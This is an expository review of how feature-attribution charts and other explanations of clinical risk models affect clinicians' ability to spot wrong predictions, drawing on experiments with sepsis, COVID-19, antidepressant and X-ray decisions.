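Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium. If they burst while someone is drawing or transporting a sample, the laboratory can report a dangerously high level for a patient whose potassium is normal. In an invented example, a man recovering from a knee replacement has a reported potassium of 7.1 mmol/L, although his true level is 4.2, the same as the reference patient's. The false value adds 1.6 to his log-odds and everything else adds 0.4, which raises his predicted risk from the reference patient's 1.3% to 8.9% and triggers an alert.

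The doctor sees potassium at the top of the chart. The man looks well, his kidneys are working normally, and he takes no drug that raises potassium. His heart tracing shows none of the changes that such a high level often causes. She repeats the test, the result is 4.2, and the software lowers its estimate of his risk to 1.9%.

The chart did not show that the first result was false, since a man with failing kidneys and a true potassium of 7.1 could have exactly the same bar. It showed which input the alert depended on, but the reasons for doubting that input came from the doctor. A chart can help her catch an error this way only if the model relies heavily on the false value, the value surprises her, and she can check it quickly. Laboratories also tend to phone the ward about a potassium of 7.1, so the chart would help more with an error that nobody phones about, such as a mistyped respiratory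 rate.

A spoiled sample can also hide an abnormal value. If the man's true potassium were 2.8, burst cells might raise the reported value to a normal 4.2. The bar for potassium would then be zero, the score would stay low, and nothing on the chart would suggest a repeat test. The doctor would also have little reason to doubt a false value that fits the clinical picture, such as the lactate from the swapped sample.

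False inputs are only one source of error:

| Why the prediction misleads | Example | What a faithful chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| An input is false | Potassium of 7.1 from a spoiled sample | A long bar for potassium, which the doctor can check |
| The model learned a pattern that is unsafe to act on | Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia | A negative bar for asthma, which the doctor has to recognise as misleading |
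| The model lacks an important fact | The patient had chemotherapy three days ago | No bar for the chemotherapy |
| Chance | A patient at 9% stays well | The same chart as for a patient at 9% who deteriorates |

None of the experiments described below planted a false lab value, so they don't test the situation in which attributions should help most.

### What an experiment has to compare

To find out whether explanations help clinicians recognise errors, researchers need to show them both correct and incorrect predictions, each with and without the explanation. Experiments often omit some of these conditions. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, and lists this among its limitations.

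Clinicians' average accuracy over right and wrong predictions doesn't show whether an explanation helps when the prediction is wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map may be due to chance. It may also combine a gain on correct predictions with a loss on wrong ones.

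An explanation can make doctors' decisions more accurate on average without helping them spot the model's errors. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors follow it 60% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. They accept 48 correct recommendations and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 56 of their decisions are correct. If a feature attribution chart leads them to follow the advice 75% of the time, still regardless of whether it is right, the number of correct decisions rises to 65. But they also accept 15 wrong recommendations instead of 12, so over-reliance has increased.

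The balance is worse for a deterioration alert, because most alerts are not followed by deterioration. If death or transfer to intensive care follows 9 alerts in 100, the same 15-point rise means that, for every 100 alerts, doctors act on one or two more patients who will deteriorate and about 14 more who won't. That may be acceptable if doctors only visit the bedside, but not if they move the patient to intensive care.

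Comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones matters because clinicians can over-rely on advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Their decisions showed no bias when they had no advice, but when a biased algorithm gave them recommendations, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-Americans.

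### Accepting wrong admission predictions

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real patients, a model that uses lab results, and many wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, took part, five specialising in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The model predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed admission or could go home. Its inputs were age, sex, breathing problems, other illnesses, five chest X-ray findings, and two blood results, white cell count and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation).

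Each clinician judged ten patients, and the model's prediction was wrong for five of them. Every case came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around the patient, and the output of a second model that was readable by itself. After viewing these, the clinicians said whether they agreed with the prediction. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but not which ones.

They agreed 86% of the time on average. Bergomi and colleagues don't give separate figures for right and wrong predictions, but a minimum follows from the numbers. The ten clinicians made 100 judgements, 50 on correct predictions and 50 on wrong ones, and 86 of the 100 were agreements. Even if the clinicians agreed with all 50 correct predictions, the other 36 agreements must have been with wrong ones:

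(86 − 50) / 50 = 72%

If the clinicians accepted only 90% of the correct predictions, they accepted 82% of the wrong ones. Individual agreement ranged from 70% to 100%, so each clinician accepted at least two of the five wrong predictions, and at least one accepted all five.

Two of the clinicians thought aloud while they worked. One of them spent more time on the patients' data in the cases with wrong predictions, which suggests that these cases seemed odd or difficult. Each still agreed with nine of the ten predictions they saw, and so with at least four of the five wrong ones.

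The SHAP explanations matched the model's output for all 50 patients in the study, including the 25 whom the model misclassified, but Shapley values always match the model's output in this way.

Bergomi and colleagues interpret the high agreement as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Their experiment can't show that the explanations caused it, because no clinician judged a prediction without one. They also didn't ask clinicians for a decision before showing them the prediction, so some may have reached the model's answer independently.

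The order of the cases may also have raised agreement. The researchers put the five correct predictions first, because early errors might have turned the clinicians against the explanations. The clinicians had therefore seen only correct predictions when they reached the sixth patient.

"Correct" also meant only that the prediction matched what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Admission decisions at the time could depend on free beds or whether someone could care for the patient at home, and the record may not include either. A clinician who agreed to send home a patient whom the hospital had admitted wasn't necessarily wrong. The interviews suggested that the misclassified patients were harder to judge, so many of them may have been borderline. The 72% is therefore a minimum for how often clinicians agreed with predictions that differed from past practice, and the share of harmful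 decisions could be much lower.

Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed least, 70% to 80% of the time. Only ten people took part, so neither pattern is reliable.

### Poor antidepressant recommendations

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, included all four comparisons. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs considered eight of the recommendations good and four poor. One poor recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

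The recommendation came with no explanation, an empty explanation (that the advice was "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which are diagnosis codes), four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or prescribing rules relevant to the patient. The four facts resemble the list of top features beside a risk score, but without numbers. The researchers scored each choice 1 for a drug the specialists considered best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. Without advice, the average score was 0.357.

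| Explanation | Good advice | Poor advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Poor advice with the four facts produced the lowest score, which was significantly lower, by 0.095, than the 0.357 for no advice (p = 0.004). Most of that drop came from the poor advice itself, which lowered the score by 0.059 when given without an explanation. Adding the four facts as an explanation lowered it by another 0.036, but Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation for poor advice.

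If the two averages were independent, their published confidence intervals would give a rough 95% interval of about −0.10 to +0.03 for the effect of the four facts. That range includes a serious harm, no effect and a slight benefit. The estimate is imprecise even with 220 people in the study because each clinician saw only one poor recommendation with each kind of explanation.

The clinicians did not notice that they were doing worse. They rated their confidence in their choice at 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, both without advice and with poor advice and the four facts. They found the poor recommendations slightly less helpful than the good ones (3.40 compared with 3.52), but the kind of explanation made no significant difference to their ratings of confidence or helpfulness.

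When the advice was good, the four facts raised the score by only 0.003 compared with no explanation, so the explanation had little benefit to offset its possible harm. A risk model on a ward might give a different result, because choosing an antidepressant involves more options than deciding whether to see a patient, and even the specialists' ratings are opinions. The screen also listed four other drugs, all reasonable, which made it easy for the clinicians to avoid the poor one.

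### Faster agreement with a risk score

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) tested a SHAP chart for CORONET, a model that helps decide whether to admit people with cancer who have COVID-19. CORONET produces a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other professionals judged five invented patients using the score alone, then five others using the score, the SHAP chart and a plot of outcomes for earlier patients with similar scores.

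In each set, the researchers included one patient for whom the model wrongly recommended discharge. Three days after chemotherapy, the first had kidney trouble and tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents into the blood. The second also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. CORONET estimates only how severe the COVID-19 is, so its chart had no bar for the reason these patients needed admission, and participants had to remember that reason themselves to reject the recommendation.

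Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice when they saw the score alone, and 11 did when they also saw the explanation. This is the only comparison in this group of studies in which clinicians made fewer errors with an attribution chart, but the difference was four people, and each condition used a different patient. Everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the second patient may have been easier, or the participants may have become more careful by then.

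The time doctors took to decide suggests a different effect. When they agreed with the model, their median decision time was 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 with the explanation (p = 0.04). When they disagreed, it was 61 seconds with the score alone and 84 with the explanation, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. A doctor who already wants to send a patient home may glance at a chart whose bars point towards discharge and stop thinking about the case, while one who disagrees with the model has to work out why the bars point the other way.

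This interpretation is plausible, but practice could also explain the faster agreement, because the explained cases always came second and participants knew the layout by then. Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some participants may have lost interest. Four of the five recommendations in each set were right, so most quick agreements were probably with correct advice, where saving ten seconds is a benefit.

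After the experiment, 13 of the 23 participants said the explanation had not changed how well they understood when and why the model goes wrong, and four said they understood this less well than before. This is consistent with the two wrong discharges, because a chart of the inputs a model used can't show what else it should have taken into account.

### Where doctors looked when the advice was unsafe

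In a more realistic experiment, doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system. Four of the six suggestions were safe and two were extreme under- or overdoses.

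The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the suggested doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where doctors asked for a senior or second opinion, 92% of the unsafe suggestions would probably not have reached the patient.

Every suggestion came with four explanations: the five most important features, the predicted change in mortality, a comparison with other doses, and three similar cases from the training data. As in Pavia, every group saw explanations, so the study can't show whether they contributed to the 83%. The eye-tracking results suggest that they contributed little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed recordings from the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment could follow reliably. They counted fixations,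 the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| Part of the room | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 |

Festor and colleagues found that doctors fixated on the screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe (p = 0.002), almost entirely because they looked more at the recommended doses. The small rise in fixations on the explanations was not statistically significant, nor did the doctors look back significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew, without investigating how the system had arrived at it.

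That conclusion is tentative. Nagendran and colleagues say that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations, and the averages did rise by a quarter. Attention is also an imperfect measure of use, since one glance at a feature list may be enough to notice something absurd. Still, the feature list drew less attention than any of the other three explanations, relative to the space it took up in the doctors' field of view. Doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

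Extreme doses are probably easier to reject than a ward model's errors. One of the unsafe suggestions was to sharply increase a drug that raises blood pressure in a patient whose pressure was already high. A predicted risk of 9% that should have been 4% is less obviously wrong. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such clearly unsafe doses may have made the doctors seem better at stopping bad advice than they would be in practice.

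Some doctors changed their own prescriptions after seeing unsafe advice. They changed their doses of the blood pressure drug by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe suggestions, compared with 0.01 after safe ones, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion. Counting only whether doctors block the advice would not capture this influence.

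### Images that showed the flaw

In the studies so far, the explanation may not have contained any sign of the error. A larger experiment with chest X-rays deliberately included such signs in its explanations. Imaging is only indirect evidence about charts of lab results, but no study of tabular records described here did this.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

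University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports how AI predictions, and heat maps explaining them, affected clinicians' accuracy. Without AI, clinicians were about 73% accurate. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with the heat maps. Other models were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover.

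This result is more convincing than the earlier ones because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see explanations or not, and because a correct reading of the heat map would have exposed the bias. But to read it correctly, a clinician had to realise that colours over the collarbones meant the model wasn't using the lungs, and then conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Jabbour made a similar point about having to understand what an explanation means.

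A chart for a tabular model would make the first step easier, because it would list "age" as the main reason for predicting pneumonia. It might make the second step harder, because age is a reasonable risk factor and a clinician could accept a long bar for it without suspecting that the model ignores everything else.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested written explanations of AI diagnoses of skin lesions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes how members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed lesions from images. Some received only the AI's diagnosis, while others also received example images or an explanation written by a large language model (software that generates text).

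When the diagnosis was wrong, members of the public became 14.6% less accurate if they saw the diagnosis alone and 21.1% less accurate if they also saw the written explanation. When the diagnosis was correct, the explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other formats did. This suggests that the explanation persuades people whether or not the diagnosis is right. The explanation also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

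The doctors were much more resistant than the public to explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Over all cases, their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanation and 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had the explanation. These overall results don't show how much the explanation changed doctors' accuracy when the diagnosis was wrong, but they are a good reason not to apply the public's results to clinicians.

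The transfusion study, which added a clinical interpretation to a SHAP chart, suggests that a written explanation may also be more persuasive than a bar chart. Hospitals that use language models to turn attributions into sentences may therefore make wrong scores both easier to read and more convincing.

### Poor advice that doctors improved on

Poor advice doesn't always leave clinicians worse off. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave each of 228 American critical care doctors four to six difficult sepsis cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and blood pressure drugs. Five specialists had rated every combination, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

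The advice came from a model that finds similar past patients and compares how many died after each treatment. The model had performed well on sepsis patients in general but worse in complex cases, which the researchers deliberately chose. They randomly assigned doctors to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for doctors without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The researchers estimate that doctors who always followed the recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions.

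The doctors seem to have used the recommendation as a starting point. The treatments form a grid, with fluids along one side and blood pressure drugs along the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of doctors who saw it chose a neighbouring square, such as the suggested amount of fluid with a different decision about the drug. Only 25.5% of doctors without advice did so, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. For poor recommendations, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

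Doctors also over-relied on the advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. Doctors who were shown a list of treatments to avoid were less likely to choose a good treatment if the model had wrongly listed it.

Sivaraman and colleagues varied how the model presented its advice but didn't compare advice with and without a list of influential features, so their experiment doesn't show whether attributions help or harm. It does show that clinicians can respond sensibly to poor advice without a chart. Several participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen the single recommendation. The researchers suggest that its simplicity left doctors more attention for the case, which a detailed chart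 might reduce.

A doctor can't adjust a ward alert in this way as easily. When a system recommends treatment, she can combine the suggested fluid with a different drug. A risk score contains no treatment plan, so she can only raise or lower her estimate of the risk and decide whether to go to the bedside.

### Failing to rescue and making it worse

Critics of explanations often combine the claim that explanations don't reduce the damage done when clinicians get wrong advice with the claim that they increase it. These two claims need different evidence.

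| Study | Design | Explanation | Comparison | Result when the advice was wrong or poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 clinicians, past COVID-19 patients | SHAP chart, decision tree and a readable model | None | Clinicians accepted at least 72% of wrong predictions |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, invented patients with depression | Four facts from the history | Same advice unexplained, and no advice | Score of 0.262 with the facts, 0.298 unexplained, 0.357 without advice |
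| Wysocki and colleagues | 23 professionals, invented cancer patients | SHAP chart and plot of past patients | Score alone, for other patients | 11 of 23 followed it with the explanation, 15 of 23 without |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 doctors in a simulated ward, 19 with eye tracking | Four kinds at once, including top features | None | Doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice, with no clear extra attention to explanations |
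| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians, X-ray cases | Heat maps | Predictions alone | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help |
| Skin lesion study, public | Images of skin lesions | Text from a language model | Diagnosis alone | Accuracy fell by 21.1% with the text, 14.6% without |
| Skin lesion study, doctors | Images of skin lesions | Text from a language model | Diagnosis alone | Doctors were more resistant than the public |
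| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 doctors, complex sepsis cases | No attributions, three formats of advice | No advice | 56.3% optimal with one recommendation, 31.8% if always followed |

The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that explanations can fail to keep clinicians from being misled by a wrong prediction. The results of the Pavia admission study and the simulated ward study are consistent with this, but they can't establish it because neither study included a group that saw the advice without an explanation.

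The evidence that explanations make wrong advice more harmful is weaker. The clearest result comes from members of the public reading text about skin lesions. Among clinicians, the antidepressant scores also suggest more harm, but the difference between explained and unexplained advice could be due to chance. The cancer study suggests the opposite, but its two conditions used different patients. There is no good evidence that attributions to lab results either increase or reduce the harm from wrong advice.

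The potassium example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could take real ward records, replace one lab value in some of them with a false one, and show half of the doctors the score alone and half the score with a chart, then count how often each group asked for a repeat test. If doctors did so 30% of the time with the score alone and 45% with the chart, about 165 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would also need to include patients with true but surprising results, because a chart that made doctors doubt every abnormal potassium would delay treatment for patients who need it.

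## Other ways to show why a patient was flagged

Instead of explaining an alert with a chart of attributions, a hospital could use a model simple enough to read directly, or tell the doctor what would have kept the score below the threshold. It could also drop explanations and show how reliable the score has been for similar patients. Each option avoids some, but not all, of the failures of attribution charts.

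### Point scores and additive models

Point scores are the simplest readable models. NEWS gives 3 points for a respiratory rate of 25 or more and none for a rate of 12 to 20, with similar bands for other vital signs. The surgical patient's rate of 26 adds exactly 3 points to her score. NEWS doesn't use blood tests, so her lactate and creatinine don't affect her score.

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each feature:

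log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is a constant and fᵢ is the curve for feature i. An explainable boosting machine learns these curves with boosted trees, each of which uses only one feature. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes other versions that learn each curve with a neural network.

Once someone has fixed a reference patient x′, the attribution for a lab is the difference between two points on its curve:

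φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′)

Suppose the lactate curve stays at −0.2 up to 1.5 mmol/L and then rises in steps to +0.7 at 3.4. Against a reference lactate of 1.2, the surgical patient's lactate gets an attribution of 0.9. The other labs don't affect this difference, so occlusion and the average over all orders both give 0.9, and the software needs no sampling. The curve also shows how a repeat test would change the score, which a single attribution bar can't. If the curve is at +0.3 for a lactate of 2.4, a repeat result of 2.4 would lower her log-odds by 0.4.

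Many additive models also include terms for a few pairs of features, which bring back the problem of dividing an interaction between two labs.

The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) disputes this and argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models wherever possible. However, three hospital studies found that boosted trees predicted better than logistic regression and point scores. *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission using machine learning* covers deterioration, *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Chinese Patients* covers deaths after a heart attack, and *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital* covers deaths among general admissions. The figures below are the chance that a model gives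 a higher risk to a patient who had the event than to one who did not.

| Outcome | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Point scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration, internal test | 87% | 83% | 69–71% |
| Deterioration, external test | 82% | 77% | 65–69% |
| Death after a heart attack | 90% | 85% | 78–81% |
| Death, general admissions | 92% | 90% | – |

These gaps probably overstate how much accuracy a readable model has to lose. Plain logistic regression fits a straight line to each feature, so it can't represent that high and low potassium are both dangerous. An additive model can, but none of the three studies tested one. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as XGBoost, while *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) cautions that additive models do worse when many features interact.

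One compromise gives a feature different curves in different circumstances, such as one lactate curve for patients with low blood pressure and another for everyone else. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model of this kind on 24 general datasets and found that it still did not perform as well as XGBoost. A hospital would have to measure the difference on its own patients.

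*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) translates a black-box model for heart transplant patients into a nomogram, a printed set of scales from which a clinician reads off points and adds them up. The nomogram explains its own predictions exactly, but it can only approximately explain the original model's score.

Making a model readable doesn't solve the problems of correlated labs and missing tests. The formula −3 × haemoglobin + 2 × haematocrit, which produced bars in opposite directions for the same anaemia, is an additive model. So is the weighted sum in which an unmeasured lactate appeared to lower the risk.

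Readable models mainly help whoever inspects them before release. In one additive model, for example, an expert could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and remove that effect. The doctor on call may benefit less. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites studies in which people made no better decisions with a readable model than with post-hoc explanations.

### Counterfactuals

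A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have changed the model's output, such as "below the threshold if lactate were 1.5". The software looks for the smallest change that is enough:

minimise Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / sᵢ, subject to f(x′) < t

Here x is the patient's record, x′ is the altered record and t is the alert threshold. Dividing by sᵢ, the usual spread of feature i, makes a change in lactate comparable with a change in respiratory rate. The developer also has to hold features such as age constant, or the altered record may include a lower age.

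Suppose the ward's alert fires at a predicted risk of 4%, and the software resets the surgical patient's results to normal values:

| Change to the record | Predicted risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | Yes |
| Respiratory rate normal | 6.1% | Yes |
| Creatinine normal | 5.1% | Yes |
| Lactate 1.5 | 3.8% | No |
| Creatinine and respiratory rate both normal | 3.5% | No |

Two counterfactuals would cancel the alert, and the doctor sees whichever is closer to the patient's actual values under the chosen distance measure. Either is easier to check than a Shapley value, because a single run of the model can confirm it. A counterfactual also answers the doctor's question about a suspect blood sample without using log-odds.

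Correlated and missing labs are still a problem for counterfactuals. Changing the haemoglobin but not the haematocrit may produce a record that no real patient could have. If the model adds risk for patients who have had a lactate test, a correct counterfactual might be that the patient would have been below the threshold if nobody had measured the lactate. This describes the model accurately, but makes no sense as a reason to worry about the patient.

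A more plausible counterfactual may be more dangerous, because "if lactate were 1.5" sounds like a treatment target. But it refers only to the recorded value, and lowering the lactate alone would cancel the alert without making the patient any safer. Carriero and colleagues point out that many users want causal explanations, which explanation methods often can't provide.

The closest evidence on this risk comes from a different kind of display. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 doctors training in critical care to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Some could select a treatment and see the risk among similar past patients who had received it. After comparing the risks for one patient, a doctor concluded that "giving diuretics is the way to go". But the figures came from hospital records, where doctors may have given diuretics mainly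 to patients who were already more stable.

Just mentioning a treatment also made doctors more likely to consider it. For that patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics considered starting them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. A counterfactual that names a lab value could draw doctors' attention to that value in the same way. A safer wording would be "The alert depends on the lactate of 3.4. Check the sample. This does not predict the effect of treatment."

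### Rules

Minimal rules, the sets of values that guarantee a prediction, can explain an alert too. If the surgical patient's remaining features stay as they are, and a normal result is the most reassuring one possible, two rules apply to her:

- A lactate of 3.4 and a creatinine of 1.9 trigger the alert, whatever the respiratory rate.
- A lactate of 3.4 and a respiratory rate of 26 trigger it, whatever the creatinine.

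To find such a rule, the software lets one more value vary at a time and checks whether any combination of values for the features allowed to vary could bring the score below the threshold. If none could, the rule doesn't need that value. For boosted trees, this requires a program that can analyze all the trees together. In *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, Peixoto Chagas and colleagues (2026) use XGBoost partly because its trees can be rewritten as logical formulas and the sign of their summed output determines the prediction.

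A rule with a guarantee avoids the averaging that can give an irrelevant feature a large Shapley value. However, the guarantee must hold for every combination of values of the features the rule leaves out, including combinations that no patient could have. With 97 features, the rule may also need many conditions, because it must hold even if the omitted features take their most reassuring values. Software can shorten the rule by requiring it to hold for only, say, 95% of a sample of altered records, but the result then depends on how the software generates the sample.

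Neither rules nor counterfactuals help with a wrong forecast, because like attributions they are the same for every patient with the same record.

### Replacing explanations with reliability cues

In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that doctors mainly need to know how far to trust each piece of advice. They propose replacing conventional explanations with "reliability metadata" about both the model in general and the individual prediction. Their examples are calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a patient is unlike the training data, and relevant reference cases.

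A model is calibrated if events follow about 9% of its 9% predictions. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* recommends that health systems ask for evidence of this, such as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − predicted_b|

The software sorts N patients into groups by predicted risk. For each group b, it compares the observed share of events with the average prediction, then averages these differences across groups, weighted by group size n_b. Suppose 9,000 patients have a predicted risk of 1% and an observed rate of 1%, while 1,000 flagged patients have a predicted risk of 9% and an observed rate of 4%. The overall error is only 0.5 percentage points, but the predicted risk for flagged patients is more than double their observed rate, so a ward needs the error for that group separately.

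A calibrated risk of 9% already reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. The estimate itself can also be uncertain, because the training data included few patients like her. If models trained on different samples of the data gave her risks from 4% to 17%, showing the doctor that range would make clear how uncertain the estimate is, which neither the 9% nor the bar chart shows.

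To warn that a patient is unusual, software can measure her distance from the training data in a way that allows for correlation. For two standardised labs with correlation ρ, one such measure is:

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.8, a patient with both at 2 standard deviations above average has a D² of 4.4, and about 11% of patients are at least as unusual. A patient with urea 2 standard deviations above average but average creatinine has a D² of 11.1, and about 0.4% of patients are at least as unusual. The warning therefore picks out the unusual combination, even though each result is unremarkable by itself.

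Such a warning could catch a mistyped respiratory rate of 62. It would miss the spoiled potassium sample that made a dangerously low value look normal, and the recent chemotherapy that the model never received as an input. It might also appear most often for very ill patients, who are rare in the training data and for whom clinicians most want a score.

A system can also show the doctor what happened to similar past patients. If nine of the 100 most similar patients deteriorated, the doctor can see where a predicted risk of 9% comes from, although chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. Patients can be matched only on what their records contain.

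The doctors in the sepsis study paid more attention to what made a patient different from similar patients than to what she had in common with them. The display listed up to three features that she shared most closely with the 100 most similar patients, but the researchers didn't see these influence anyone's reasoning. It also listed features that set her apart. When it flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence, decided that the problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Doctors also reconsidered plans that few colleagues had chosen for similar patients. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* shows how these displays changed the doctors' thinking, but with five or six decisions per display and case, it can't establish that they made better decisions.

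There is little direct evidence that reliability cues work better than explanations. Cabitza and Parimbelli argue their case in a letter, without an experiment. In their review, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) call for better measurement of uncertainty in medical AI, but they do not show that doctors would use it well. Fok and Weld report that most studies found explanations no better than displaying the model's accuracy or confidence. That supports choosing the simpler display, but both could be equally unhelpful.

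*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. Confidence signals and relevant, high-quality explanations were among the factors that influenced this. In one of these studies, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. This is evidence against dropping explanations altogether, although a score that combines both outcomes can hide poor performance on the incorrect recommendations. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, additional information made no significant difference to physicians' confidence or their ratings of the system's effectiveness. These ratings don't show whether the information changed how likely physicians were to believe the system when it was wrong.

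The best reason to add reliability cues is that they can use earlier patients' outcomes, which attribution formulas leave out. Suppose a hospital finds that deterioration followed 11% of alerts based on a fresh lactate result but only 4% of those based on a result more than 12 hours old. Printing the 4% figure beside an alert based on an older result would let the doctor see how often such alerts had been followed by deterioration, which an attribution bar for lactate cannot show.

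### Printing the facts beside each result

Several failures need only a better label. For the surgical patient, the display could look like this:

| Test | Latest result | Usual range | Earlier result | Sample taken | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.4 | 0.5–2.0 | 1.6 at 22:00 | 04:00 | Raises risk |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.9 | 0.6–1.1 | 1.0 at admission | 04:00 | Raises risk |
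| Respiratory rate | 26 | 12–20 | 18 at midnight | 04:00 | Raises risk |
| Bilirubin | Never measured | – | – | – | Slightly lowers risk: no test done |

The doctor can use the sample time to spot an outdated result and the last row to tell a missing test from a normal one. Earlier values help her catch a typing error and distinguish a new problem from a chronic one. A patient whose creatinine has been 2.1 for months needs a different response from one whose creatinine has nearly doubled since admission.

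The usual range for a lab test may differ from the model's reference. If the chart compares patients with the average inpatient, a creatinine of 1.2 could be above the usual range and still lower the score. The display should label each comparison with the reference it uses.

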